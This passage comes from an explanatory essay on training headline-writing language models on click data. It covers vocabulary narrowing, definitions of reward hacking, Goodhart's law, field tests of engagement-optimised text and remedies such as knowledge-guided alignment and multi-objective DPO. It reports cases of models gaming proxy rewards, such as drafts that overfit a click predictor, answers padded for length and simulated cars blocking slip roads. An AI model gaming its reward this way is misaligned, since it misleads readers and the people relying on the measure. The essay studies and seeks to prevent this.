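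Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another. Both estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be put directly into the formula for a whole headline. Predictable answers may also be clearer or better organised than other answers with the same correctness score. But if raters do favour familiar text, more ratings won't remove the effect, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out.

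It's unclear whether people who click share this preference for familiar wording. A rater has to read both answers, while a reader scrolling past a headline may click because something looks unusual. The preference can't explain the rise of "shocking", because the untrained model seldom used the word and favoring familiar wording would have made it rarer. It could help explain why other rare words vanished.

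### Turning down the randomness

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it writes. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word with the probability it has assigned to that word. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words more strongly, and at zero the model always picks the top one. If the opening is treated as a single choice, a temperature of 0.7 would cut the effective number of openings after training from 2.2 to 1.7. At zero, opening A would appear every time. If A were also the most likely opening for every other article, it would start every headline on the site.

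A low temperature can thus make a modest preference look like a total collapse. Sudhir's slides don't give the temperature used for the Yale results. If it was below 1, some of the overuse came from how the researchers generated the headlines.

Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. At 1.5, the effective number of openings would rise to 3.0 out of five, but the model would also make normally unlikely mistakes more often. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which prompts called for an even choice between several options but the models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the top option led by more than 14 on the log scale, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

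None of the research on squeezing, familiarity or temperature used click data. Nor has anyone measured how varied a headline model's output is before imitation, after imitation and after DPO. The only evidence from click data is the end result on the Yale slides. Choosing winners by coin toss would help here too, this time for every headline pair. Any narrowing that remained couldn't come from readers' tastes, so it would have to come from noise or the training method.

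### Overused words in chat assistants

Research on ordinary preference training, where people compare answers for quality, is much more advanced. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained by imitation, but produced less varied output. Later work often starts from that finding.

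Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the words that such training promotes. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights and had each version continue them. One version was from before the model's training as a chat assistant, which included DPO, and the other was from after it. The chat version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The ratio for "nuanced" is unreliable, because 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the whole sample. But the chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

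Chat training involves more than learning from preferences, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the promoted words and one with few. They recruited participants mainly from Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After exclusions, participants had chosen the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

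This supports the idea that raters' tastes matter, but the preference is too small to explain the largest increases on its own. With beta at 0.1, a 52.4% win rate multiplies the odds of the wordier version by about 2.6, and that increase is for a group of words together. "Nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, even though participants preferred the wordier version in only 46.6% of the pairs where it contained that word. Meta's raters may have had different tastes, or other parts of the training may have promoted the word.

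Motwani and colleagues found more repetition after training on an AI judge's scores. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to write short stories, using either a fixed checklist of criteria or criteria introduced one at a time. In the second method, the judge compared stories instead of scoring each one separately.

| Model | Repetition score | Entropy kept during training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 | – |
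| Fixed checklist | 13.58 | 73% |
| Criteria added gradually | 7.52 | 93% |

The fixed checklist made the stories 18% more repetitive. The gradual method reduced repetition by about a third, although entropy also fell slightly. Further training on a reward can therefore make a model's phrasing less repetitive, even despite a small loss of entropy.

### Does preference training really narrow style?

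Mahapatra argues that preference training doesn't cause the recognisable style of AI writing. He counted 24 features, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in essays by 13 models, and compared their frequency with human text. He had versions of four of the models from before and after chat training. Average overuse of these features rose in three of them and fell in one, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

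| Model | Change in average overuse | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +138% | 0.46 |

The test can't detect a rise of 1,194%, so it can't show that there is no effect. It is weak because it averages 24 very uneven features, and one of them can dominate the average. For OLMo, that feature was headings, which the chat version used about 2,000 times as often as humans do. According to Mahapatra, only the two Llama models had reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their results went in opposite directions.

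Juzek and Ward studied the same Llama 3.2 model that appears in this table. With thousands of abstracts and a separate test for each word, they found hundreds of words whose use had clearly increased. Mahapatra found that average overuse nearly tripled but could not rule out chance. The disagreement therefore comes more from the statistics than from the model's behaviour.

Mahapatra does have evidence that some habits begin earlier. Before any chat training, Llama 3.1 used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text did. He suggests this is partly because the models were asked for an explanatory essay and so wrote formal prose, while the human sample contains all kinds of documents. That is a fair objection to many comparisons of AI and human writing, but it applies less to Juzek and Ward, who compared continuations of the same abstracts.

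Mahapatra also measures something other than variety, since a model can use semicolons far less than people do and still write a different essay each time. He accepts that preference training may reduce variety on the standard measures, so his results don't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding. The evidence that such training reduces variety is fairly strong, but it is less clear how much the training contributes to the familiar AI style.

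### Narrow and sensational are different faults

Models can overuse words that aren't sensational, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". A bank's model might begin every email with "An update on your account" and never exaggerate. Unequal rewards or a training method that favours common words can be enough to narrow a model's vocabulary. For a model to become sensational, something in the data must also make sensational wording look successful.

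A model can also be sensational without having a narrow vocabulary. Suppose it puts a sensational adjective in 43.7% of its headlines but uses 60 such adjectives equally often. Each one then appears in about 0.7% of headlines, no more often than "shocking" did before the Yale model's training. A search for overused words would miss the sensationalism.

Even the real rise of "shocking" accounts for little loss of variety. If the headlines started with an effective vocabulary of about 670 words, which is plausible for English, and "shocking" grew to 3% of all words while the shares of the other words shrank in proportion, the effective vocabulary would fall by only about 6%.

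A publisher therefore has to check for each fault separately, and fixing one may leave the other. In the five-opening example, an editor might ban opening A as too lurid. If the model then redistributed A's share among the other openings in proportion to their probabilities, opening B would start 75% of all headlines.

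## Is this reward hacking, or do readers want such headlines?

*From What Works to Why It Works*, a paper by Yale researchers, calls the rise of the word "shocking" reward hacking in its abstract. A publisher that earns its money from page views might disagree, because a model that wins more clicks would be doing what the publisher wanted. Upworthy's readers had slightly preferred emotional headlines, and the model wrote more of them.

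Whether such headlines count as reward hacking therefore depends on a goal other than engagement, such as satisfaction, trust, accuracy, loyalty or sales. The same headlines can serve one of these goals and harm another. The publisher has to decide which goal matters, and no experiment can settle that choice.

Reward hacking can be a problem even for a publisher that cares only about clicks, because training maximises an estimate of what wins clicks. If "shocking" raises this estimate while readers click no more than before, the model has hacked the estimate. If readers click more but then feel cheated, it has hacked clicks as a measure of reader satisfaction. Readers may also click more and be happy with what they find. The 43.7% figure is consistent with all three possibilities, and there seem to be no published results from testing the Yale model's headlines on real visitors.

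### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies, meaning ways of behaving, and here each policy is a model that writes headlines. Let *J*₁(π) be the average proxy reward that policy π earns, and *J*₂(π) its average true reward, which measures the real goal. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′, among those under consideration, for which

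$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some policy change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The table gives invented results per 1,000 impressions for four versions of a headline model.

| Model | Clicks | Satisfied readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 15 | 12 |
| Lightly trained | 18 | 14 |
| Trained further | 19 | 13 |
| Heavily trained | 20 | 9 |

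Clicks are a hackable proxy for satisfaction here, because the next model after the lightly trained one gets more clicks but satisfies fewer readers.

With almost any proxy, some change in policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can mix behaviours in any proportion, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them is constant. Suppose plain headlines get 15 clicks and 12 satisfied readers, mysterious ones 18 and 13, and lurid ones 20 and 16. Both measures rank the three styles in the same order, but a model that writes half plain and half lurid headlines averages 17.5 clicks and 14 satisfied readers. Switching from that mixture to mysterious headlines raises clicks to 18 and lowers satisfied readers to 13.

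Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite, although the theorem that proves this needed an extra technical condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added. Nothing guarantees that clicks are one of these proxies, and reading time, subscriptions and survey scores are almost certainly hackable too. A publisher can therefore use the definition to see that training could go wrong, but not to tell whether a particular model has gone wrong.

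Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a narrower definition that is more useful for this purpose. They start from a base policy, which for a headline model would be the reference model. A measure counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across what the base policy does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

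$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here *R* is the true reward. By this standard, only the heavily trained model in the table is reward hacking, since it satisfies 9 readers and the reference model satisfies 12. The version before it loses some of the possible benefit but still satisfies more readers than the reference model.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on several simulated tasks. In one, self-driving cars were supposed to shorten commutes, with average traffic speed as the proxy. The cars learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited. They also trained a language model on the score of a small reward model, with a larger one representing the true goal. Without a penalty for drifting from the base policy, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

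Requiring clicks to correlate with satisfaction before calling a result reward hacking avoids blaming training for a badly chosen measure. If readers of the reference model's most-clicked headlines were no more satisfied than other readers, clicks were never a proxy for satisfaction. No one seems to have published an estimate of this correlation for headlines.

The answer can also depend on the choice of base policy. A publisher that replaces its editors with a model should compare the model with those editors, because a trained model might serve readers better than a dull reference model but worse than the editors it replaced.

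### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in headline training.

The regressional kind comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest value also selects for a large error. Headlines that win tests are therefore partly lucky and will tend to do less well next time.

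Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which the measure worked. Manheim and Garrabrant divide them into two types. In the first, the learned relationship was an approximation good enough only for ordinary cases. A click predictor trained on editors' headlines may fail in this way when a model calls a library's opening hours shocking. In the second, the relationship itself changes past some threshold. Readers may enjoy an occasional "shocking" but ignore or resent the word when it is everywhere, so even a predictor that was perfectly accurate before the word spread could be wrong afterwards.

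Causal failures happen when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it track the goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* places its "affordable" and "Happy Monday!" examples in this category.

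Headline training is especially prone to causal failure because it leaves the article unchanged. In a publisher's records, popular articles may also be the ones readers liked most, since a good story brings both clicks and satisfaction. A new headline can bring more clicks without improving the story, so the extra clicks are worth having only if they come from people who would have enjoyed the article but overlooked it under the old headline.

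An adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims, such as a publisher that wants traffic from a social network's news feed while the network wants contented users. A headline model can go wrong without such aims. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that later models might not be.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If a few fabricated headlines would attract an enormous number of clicks, strong optimisation will tend to find them.

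### Do clicks rise in practice?

Field tests show that text selected or trained for engagement can get more of it from real people. Meta trained AdLlama, described by Jiang and colleagues, with a reward model based on clicks. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, left the writing model unchanged and guided its drafts with a predictor trained on old A/B tests, then tested the drafts on live traffic. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, used a reward model trained on clicks at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, to choose between ChatGPT's subject line for an email and the opening words of the post inside it.

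| Test | Size and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Facebook advertisements | 34,849 advertisers, about 640,000 versions, 10 weeks | Click-through rate up 6.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, promotional email | 5.1 million recipients, 50 versions, 3 batches | Best AI version opened 45.1% more often than best human version |
| Lee and colleagues, phone notification | 2.7 million recipients, 13 versions | Same comparison, 46.7% |
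| Lee and colleagues, second email | 2.1 million recipients, 32 versions | Same comparison, 36.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues, email subject lines | Size and duration not given | Visits up 1%, weekly users up 0.4%, advertising revenue up 1% |

The Facebook result is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%. It also reflects the advertisers' choices as well as the model's output, because an advertiser had to approve every text before users saw it. Advertisers given AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so they apparently liked its suggestions.

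Jiang and colleagues didn't report purchases or ask Facebook users what they thought. A 6.3% fall in purchases per click would cancel out the whole gain in clicks. Nothing suggests that purchases per click fell, but the test can't rule it out.

Lee and colleagues calculated their gains by comparing the best of many AI versions with the best of a few human ones. The main test had 40 AI versions and 10 human ones, and no more than half of the AI versions beat the human average. The top six were all AI versions, which would happen about 24% of the time if AI and human texts were equally good. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from testing so many candidates. They also didn't report purchases.

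Their work also contains a small, clear case of a model hacking its predictor. They had the writing model repeatedly revise its drafts using the predictor's rankings, and checked the drafts with another predictor trained on separate experiments. After one round, the drafts had gained 0.32 points on the guiding predictor and 0.36 on the independent one. After a second round, the gain on the guiding predictor was slightly higher, at 0.33, but the gain on the independent one had fallen to 0.22. The researchers therefore used only one round in the live tests. Even so, the email the predictor ranked highest came 43rd out of 50 with real recipients.

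Panagiotis Angelopoulos, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra developed that kind of predictor in *Causal alignment* (2024). It is trained on three versions from the same A/B test and learns that changing the middle performer into the best one is better than changing it into the worst. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that they also fine-tuned language models on A/B tests, and that the resulting email subject lines got more clicks than human-written ones. Its summary doesn't give the test's size or duration, the size of the gain, or any outcome after the click.

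The Nextdoor test is the only one in the table that measured results beyond the message itself, and both visits and advertising revenue rose. ChatGPT's subject lines alone had reduced visits, by 2.8% even with the best instructions, but adding the reward model produced a gain. However, ChatGPT was instructed to take its wording from the post, and the reward model could only choose between two fairly modest options, so a model free to write anything might not do as well. Visits and advertising revenue are also forms of engagement, so these increases don't show that people were glad they had opened the email.

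One of Nextdoor's examples shows how hard it can be to tell clickbait from a helpful subject line. A post began "Good morning neighbors", and ChatGPT gave it the subject line "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car". ChatGPT's line won more clicks than the post's opening. It is more lurid, but it also tells people what the post is about.

Two other projects on marketing emails looked beyond opens and clicks. *Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports three experiments with more than a million users of a video game company. AI revisions raised opens by up to 22% and clicks by up to 20%, but their effects on long-term retention varied. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes a test at an online wine shop, where a model trained on five years of the shop's most successful emails performed about as well as human writers, judged by projected annual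 profit. Together the projects suggest that a large gain in opens needn't bring a matching gain in loyalty or profit, though neither shows that engaging emails drive customers away.

### What do people say about clickbait?

People generally tell researchers that they dislike clickbait. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) showed 203 adults mock social media posts. Some were true and some false, and both kinds came in a clickbait style and a plain one. Participants rated how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed.

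Participants weren't keen to engage with any of the posts, and clickbait made them less so. It also made posts seem less truthful and credible, especially when the posts were accurate. If this holds outside the experiment, a careful newspaper has more to lose than a careless one from a model that writes sensational headlines. Participants who knew less about how news media work were more inclined to find clickbait credible, while the drop in engagement occurred mainly among those who knew more.

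The experiment didn't measure clicks, and someone can open a post out of curiosity without wanting to like it or share it under their own name. Each participant also saw both styles, which made the comparison more precise but may have made the experiment's purpose easy to guess.

Facebook had reached a similar view of clickbait 12 years earlier. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, explained that posts with clickbait headlines rose in users' feeds because they drew many clicks. But when the company surveyed people, they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article 80% of the time. The announcement doesn't say how many people took part. Facebook began to check how long people who clicked a link stayed away, and whether they then liked or discussed it. Many clicks with few likes or comments counted against a post.

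Measures such as reading time are also proxies. The media trade publication Digiday objected that measuring reading time might punish publishers that deliver news efficiently. Someone who needs only the library's new closing time can learn it in ten seconds and leave satisfied.

Facebook's 2014 change did not end the problem. Fortune (2016) reported another change that closely resembled it. Writing for the journalism site Nieman Lab in May, Bilton (2017) described a further change targeting headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate, which Facebook was by then treating as separate faults.

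### Why answers and clicks disagree

A headline can get more clicks even when most readers prefer another, because a survey measures everyone's preference while click-through rate depends on the few who click. Suppose 3,000 people see a plain headline and 45 click, and another 3,000 see a lurid one and 60 click. In a survey, 80% of this audience might still say they prefer the plain headline. The other 20% of those who saw the lurid headline would be 600 people, ten times the number who clicked it.

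People click before they have read the article, so a click can reflect curiosity but not satisfaction with what they found. Someone may click on every headline about a mystery "one thing" and regret it each time. Researchers can use surveys to ask readers about that regret and about trust.

But surveys can also mislead, because people may give the answer that makes them look serious or may not know what would tempt them on a busy page. Judging headlines is also a different task from choosing what to read, so the human raters' preference for the Yale team's remedy over standard fine-tuning may not reflect what people would choose. Similarly, language models predict clicks much better after training on click records than when simply asked to predict them.

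People's clicks are therefore better evidence of what they will open than their answers to questions are, but the answers are better evidence of what they approve of. To find out whether an article gave readers what they expected from the headline, a publisher has to ask people who clicked on it and read the article.

### A word that was rare in the tests

"Shocking" was presumably uncommon on Upworthy, so the site's tests can't show how readers would respond if the word appeared in more than four out of ten headlines.

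Let *q* be the share of headlines with the word, and *g*(*q*) the percentage by which the word raises clicks on a headline when its share is *q*. The site's overall gain is then

$$\text{gain for the site} = q \times g(q)$$

A test run when the word is rare measures *g* at a share near zero. Suppose it finds a gain of about 6%. If the gain stayed the same as the word spread, using the word in 43.7% of headlines would raise the site's clicks by 2.6%. Now suppose instead that the gain shrinks steadily as the word spreads, reaches zero at a share of 30% and then turns negative.

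| Share of headlines with the word | Effect on each of those headlines | Effect on the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | +5.9% | +0.04% |
| 15% | +3.0% | +0.45% |
| 43.7% | −2.7% | −1.2% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how an accurate test can lead to a bad decision. The best share is 15%, and a model trained on tests from the first row cannot find it.

Repeating the tests would help, because once the word was common, new tests would show it losing, and retraining could correct the model. AdLlama didn't have this protection, because Jiang and colleagues trained it once on past results. They acknowledge that the variety of advertisements across the platform also matters to users. Their test probably couldn't measure that effect, since most of the advertisements people saw would have come from advertisers outside the test.

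Even repeated A/B tests can miss two kinds of damage. First, a lurid headline may take clicks from others on the same page, so that each headline gains when it changes style but the page gains nothing when they all do. Second, lurid headlines may drive readers away. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers, who all click on 2% of plain headlines. Half of them like lurid headlines and click on 3% of those, while the other half click on only 1%. A test finds no difference between the styles. The site switches to lurid headlines anyway, and half of the readers who dislike them stop visiting. The remaining 750 readers click on 2.3% of lurid headlines and still click on 2% of plain ones. A new test would therefore show lurid headlines getting 17% more clicks than plain ones, even though the average headline now gets 17.5 clicks, down from 20.

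Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether sensational words or curiosity gaps lose their effect as readers see more of them. Nextdoor checked its reward model daily and planned to retrain it if accuracy fell by more than 10%, so its engineers expected tastes or topics to shift, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Facebook needed new measures against clickbait in 2016 and 2017, which is weak evidence that clickbait didn't quickly stop working, although publishers may have kept it effective by inventing new forms.

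The Upworthy archive could provide some evidence. It covers more than two years, so researchers could estimate a device's effect month by month, leaving out the period with faulty randomisation. A decline would be suggestive, but Upworthy's audience and editors also changed over that time.

### How to tell whether a model is hacking its reward

A decisive experiment would randomly assign readers instead of headlines and keep each reader in the same group for several months. One group would see headlines by the reference model, another by the trained model, and a third by the editors. Readers in the second group would see the new style as often as the trained model produces it, and the publisher would notice if people left.

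The publisher would need to measure its chosen goal as well as clicks. To measure satisfaction, it could ask a random sample of people who finished an article whether the headline described it fairly. To measure accuracy, it could have people who have read the article check the headline against it. It could track return visits, cancelled subscriptions and purchases to measure loyalty and sales.

Publishers should count satisfied readers per 1,000 impressions, as in the earlier table. There, light training lowered the share of satisfied clickers from 80% to 78%, but it drew enough extra clicks that the number of satisfied readers rose. A publisher that looked only at the percentage would reject the better model.

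| Trained model compared with reference model | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Higher predicted reward, no more clicks | It is hacking the predictor |
| More clicks, chosen goal no worse | It isn't hacking, and readers may well want these headlines |
| More clicks, chosen goal worse | It is hacking clicks, provided that clicks tracked the goal before training |

The publisher could check the condition in the last row by measuring how clicks and satisfaction vary together across the reference model's headlines. Testing several saved versions of the trained model would also show where further training stops helping. The publisher could isolate the effect of repetition by showing separate groups of readers versions of the site where "shocking" appears in 1%, 15% or 44% of headlines.

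A large publisher could run such experiments. If 40% of readers normally return within a month, an experiment with about 37,500 readers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 39%.

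## What keeps a click-trained model from writing clickbait?

Engineers can limit how much training changes a model, reward it for something besides clicks, tell it why some headlines got more clicks, steer it while it writes, or choose more carefully among its drafts. Several of these methods have reduced sensational wording or repetition. But no published test seems to show that any of them keeps the extra clicks while also removing the clickbait and satisfying more readers.

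### Moving the model less

The cheapest remedy is to raise beta or stop training earlier, because both keep the model closer to the reference model. They hold back good changes along with bad ones, though. Suppose "shocking" adds 0.47 to a headline's reward, as in the earlier calculation, and a concrete detail adds 0.2. The reference model uses the word in 0.7% of headlines and gives a concrete detail in 20%. If training reaches its optimum, the shares become:

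| Beta | Headlines with "shocking" | Headlines with a concrete detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% | 65% |

A beta of 0.5 keeps "shocking" rare, but it also gives up most of the gain in concrete headlines.

A higher beta also cannot correct a mistaken reward. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, only the learned reward determines which one the trained model favours. If the worse of two such headlines has the higher reward, raising beta shrinks its lead in probability but never reverses it.

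Early stopping works better with a signal for when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward hacking in chat models. Stopping training when the detector raised an alarm produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher than those from training with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. A publisher could do something similar by measuring the share of outputs from each saved version of its model that contain "shocking" and stopping once it passes, say, 3%, though this would also end any other improvements still under way.

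Other ways of restraining the model may work better than the usual penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from penalising steep gradients, which favours models that are barely affected by small changes to their weights. Its experiments covered chat and mathematics, not headlines.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative training on stored data made reward hacking worse when reasoning models later trained online. If headline models behave the same way, a high beta in the first round could make reward hacking worse when a publisher retrains on live clicks.

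### Penalising clickbait

An engineer could instead subtract points for clickbait. Suppose "stunning" also appears in 0.7% of headlines before training and adds 0.4 to the reward, slightly less than "shocking", and no headline uses both words. With beta at 0.1, training would put "shocking" in 36% of headlines and "stunning" in 18%. Subtracting 0.47 from the reward of every headline with "shocking" would reduce that word's share to about 0.5%, but raise that of "stunning" to 28%.

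A longer list of banned words would help, but the model can still withhold the key fact in sober language. A clickbait classifier catches more kinds of clickbait than a list does, but its score is another proxy, and training will favour whatever clickbait it misses. The scorer that gave a garbled Chinese headline 0.99996 out of 1 shows how large such errors can be.

The Yale researchers tried penalising clickbait directly, but *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that this did not improve the headlines on all measures at once.

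### Telling the model why headlines won

Their own method, knowledge-guided alignment, gives the model explanations as well as results. It has four steps.

1. A reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem before answering, receives a small batch of preference pairs. It has to explain why one headline did better than the other. Its explanations become hypotheses, for example that headlines do better when they follow a protagonist or contain details relevant to the audience.
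2. The researchers check each hypothesis by its effect on the quality of generated headlines. They do this across the whole training set, so a hypothesis has to help with more than the few articles that suggested it.
3. A search looks for the best set of hypotheses. Two that work well alone may repeat or contradict each other, and 20 candidates already allow more than a million different sets.
4. The researchers fine-tune the writing model with the chosen set, which they call the knowledge block, *K*. Instead of learning which headline suits article *x*, the model learns which headline suits *x* given *K*.

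The second step is essential because a reasoning model will explain a lucky win as readily as a real one. The winning death penalty headline led by only seven clicks, but anyone asked why it won could still find a reason. Strong models also misjudge readers even when the result is clear. When simply asked to choose, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the wrong headline in 28% of Jung and An's test pairs. Sudhir warns that not all the hypotheses will be valid.

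Across the 23,437 tested headlines, human evaluators preferred the new method's versions 38% of the time, preferred those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time, and chose neither 30.5% of the time. Among evaluators who chose one, about 55% favoured the new method, so Sudhir's claim that it won "handily" is rather generous. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the *p*-value is below 0.001, which implies roughly 1,800 judgements or more.

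The new method also reduced clickbait, exaggeration and vocabulary collapse, although the researchers didn't explicitly target any of them. This is its most attractive result, because a publisher can't list every fault in advance.

Its advantage over standard fine-tuning was largest when training data was scarce. Sudhir's slides show much higher engagement performance with a quarter of the A/B tests. That is plausible, because a rare word's record depends even more on luck when there are fewer tests, while a hypothesis about protagonists can still be checked against hundreds of pairs with different wording.

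The researchers also tested hypotheses from human experts, from a language model working without the data, and from four existing hypothesis-generation programs. Like the direct penalties, each fell short on at least one measure. Sudhir suggests that a firm without A/B tests could take its hypotheses from journals or its managers' experience, though the result for human experts suggests that these would be a weaker substitute.

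### Are the hypotheses true?

A hypothesis passes the second step if it helps the model write better headlines. That makes it a useful instruction, but it may still be false about readers. For example, telling a model that readers like protagonists might improve its headlines because it then writes about a person instead of adding an adjective, even if readers don't care about protagonists. A true hypothesis could also fail this step because the model is bad at following it.

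The content of the hypotheses seems to matter, because the sets from other sources did less well. But the winning set came from a search for hypotheses that improved the headlines, so it would probably have beaten the other sets even if all of them were equally true.

It is also unclear why the knowledge block makes a word like "shocking" less common. In the formula for the ideal trained model, the word's reward advantage multiplies its odds by the same factor with or without the block in the prompt. So the block must make the word rarer before training, lower its estimated advantage, or change what the model learns before training stops. Perhaps many winning headlines with "shocking" also focused on a protagonist, and the block helped the model learn from the protagonist instead of the adjective.

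To help settle this, researchers could train one model with the real block of hypotheses and another with a placebo, a block of equal length that states the opposite, then count how often each writes "shocking". If the false hypotheses worked as well as the real ones, the block would be acting only as a constraint. Only a new headline test that varied one feature at a time could show whether a hypothesis is true of readers.

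A publisher that only wants less clickbait may not need to know, but it should still read the block before using it, because one of the researchers' examples of a validated hypothesis is the curiosity gap, the classic clickbait device. Editors can delete a line like that more easily than they can remove a habit stored in billions of weights.

### Rewarding restraint as well as engagement

Another approach is to train on two goals at once. Mengjie Cheng, Elie Ofek and Hema Yoganarasimhan tried this in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, using 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from 2019 to 2021. They wanted to make the articles more engaging without making them more politically divisive.

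The study measured engagement by ratings from GPT-4o mini, not by clicks. The model scored each article from 1 to 10 for engagement and for polarisation. On about 1,000 articles, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarisation. Among the original articles, each extra point of engagement went with about 1.1 extra points of polarisation, and controlling for topic hardly changed this.

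GPT-4o mini then rewrote every article in a more engaging and a less engaging version. The more engaging versions were also more polarising, with a median score of 7 compared with 6 for the originals. The researchers used the rewrites to train Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, first by having it imitate the engaging versions and then by DPO. The result shows the effect of training a model on text that another model wrote to be engaging.

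For the second goal, they used multi-objective DPO. They first trained a reward, *r_p*, that is higher for less polarising text. Then they changed the DPO loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)] - w_p\,[r_p(y_w)-r_p(y_l)]}{w_e}\right)$$

Here *y_w* is the more engaging version, *s* is the shift from the reference model as before, and *w_e* and *w_p* are the weights on engagement and restraint, which add up to 1. If the engaging version is also the more polarising one, the second bracket is negative. This makes the loss smaller, so training pushes less hard towards that version.

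Suppose the engaging version leads by 1 point on the engagement reward and trails by 0.6 on restraint. With equal weights, its combined lead is 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2. At a beta of 0.1, ideal training would multiply its odds against the other version by about 7, compared with about 22,000 if only engagement counted.

The researchers compared both trained models with the original articles, using equal weights and four kinds of rater. The table gives the average change on the 10-point scales.

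| Rater | Engagement, one goal | Engagement, two goals | Polarisation, one goal | Polarisation, two goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +2.57 | +2.13 | +1.75 | +0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.49 | +1.82 | +1.15 | +0.88 |
| One hired person | +1.39 | +1.31 | +1.89 | +1.42 |
| 180 students | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.23 | −0.20 |

Training for engagement alone made the articles more polarising, according to all four sets of ratings. Adding the second goal reduced that increase, by more than half according to Gemini's scores and by about a quarter according to Claude's and the hired person's. The students' ratings are less certain than the paper's significance tests imply. Each student read three different articles, and their ratings varied so much that neither +0.23 nor −0.20 is clearly different from zero. The difference between the two models is better supported (*p* ≈ 0.03).

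A publisher can adjust the balance, at a price. The researchers trained nine models with weights on restraint from 0.1 to 0.9. Across that range, polarisation fell by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1. Changing the reference model worked better. When they started from a model that imitated the less polarising rewrites, the two-goal version ended up 0.78 points less polarising than the originals and about as engaging. Beta holds a model close to its starting point, so it makes sense to choose a good one. (Simply asking ChatGPT to balance the two goals didn't work, because its articles hardly changed when the researchers changed the weights in the prompt.)

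A second goal can also fail if its weight is too low. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) found that training on several goals often improves some and worsens others. They show that a goal improves, at least at first, if its reward tends to be high when the combined score is high. Suppose the rewards for engagement and restraint have equal variance and a correlation of −0.6. Restraint then improves only if its weight is above 37.5% of the total. At 30%, training would make the text more polarising even though the combined score includes a reward for restraint.

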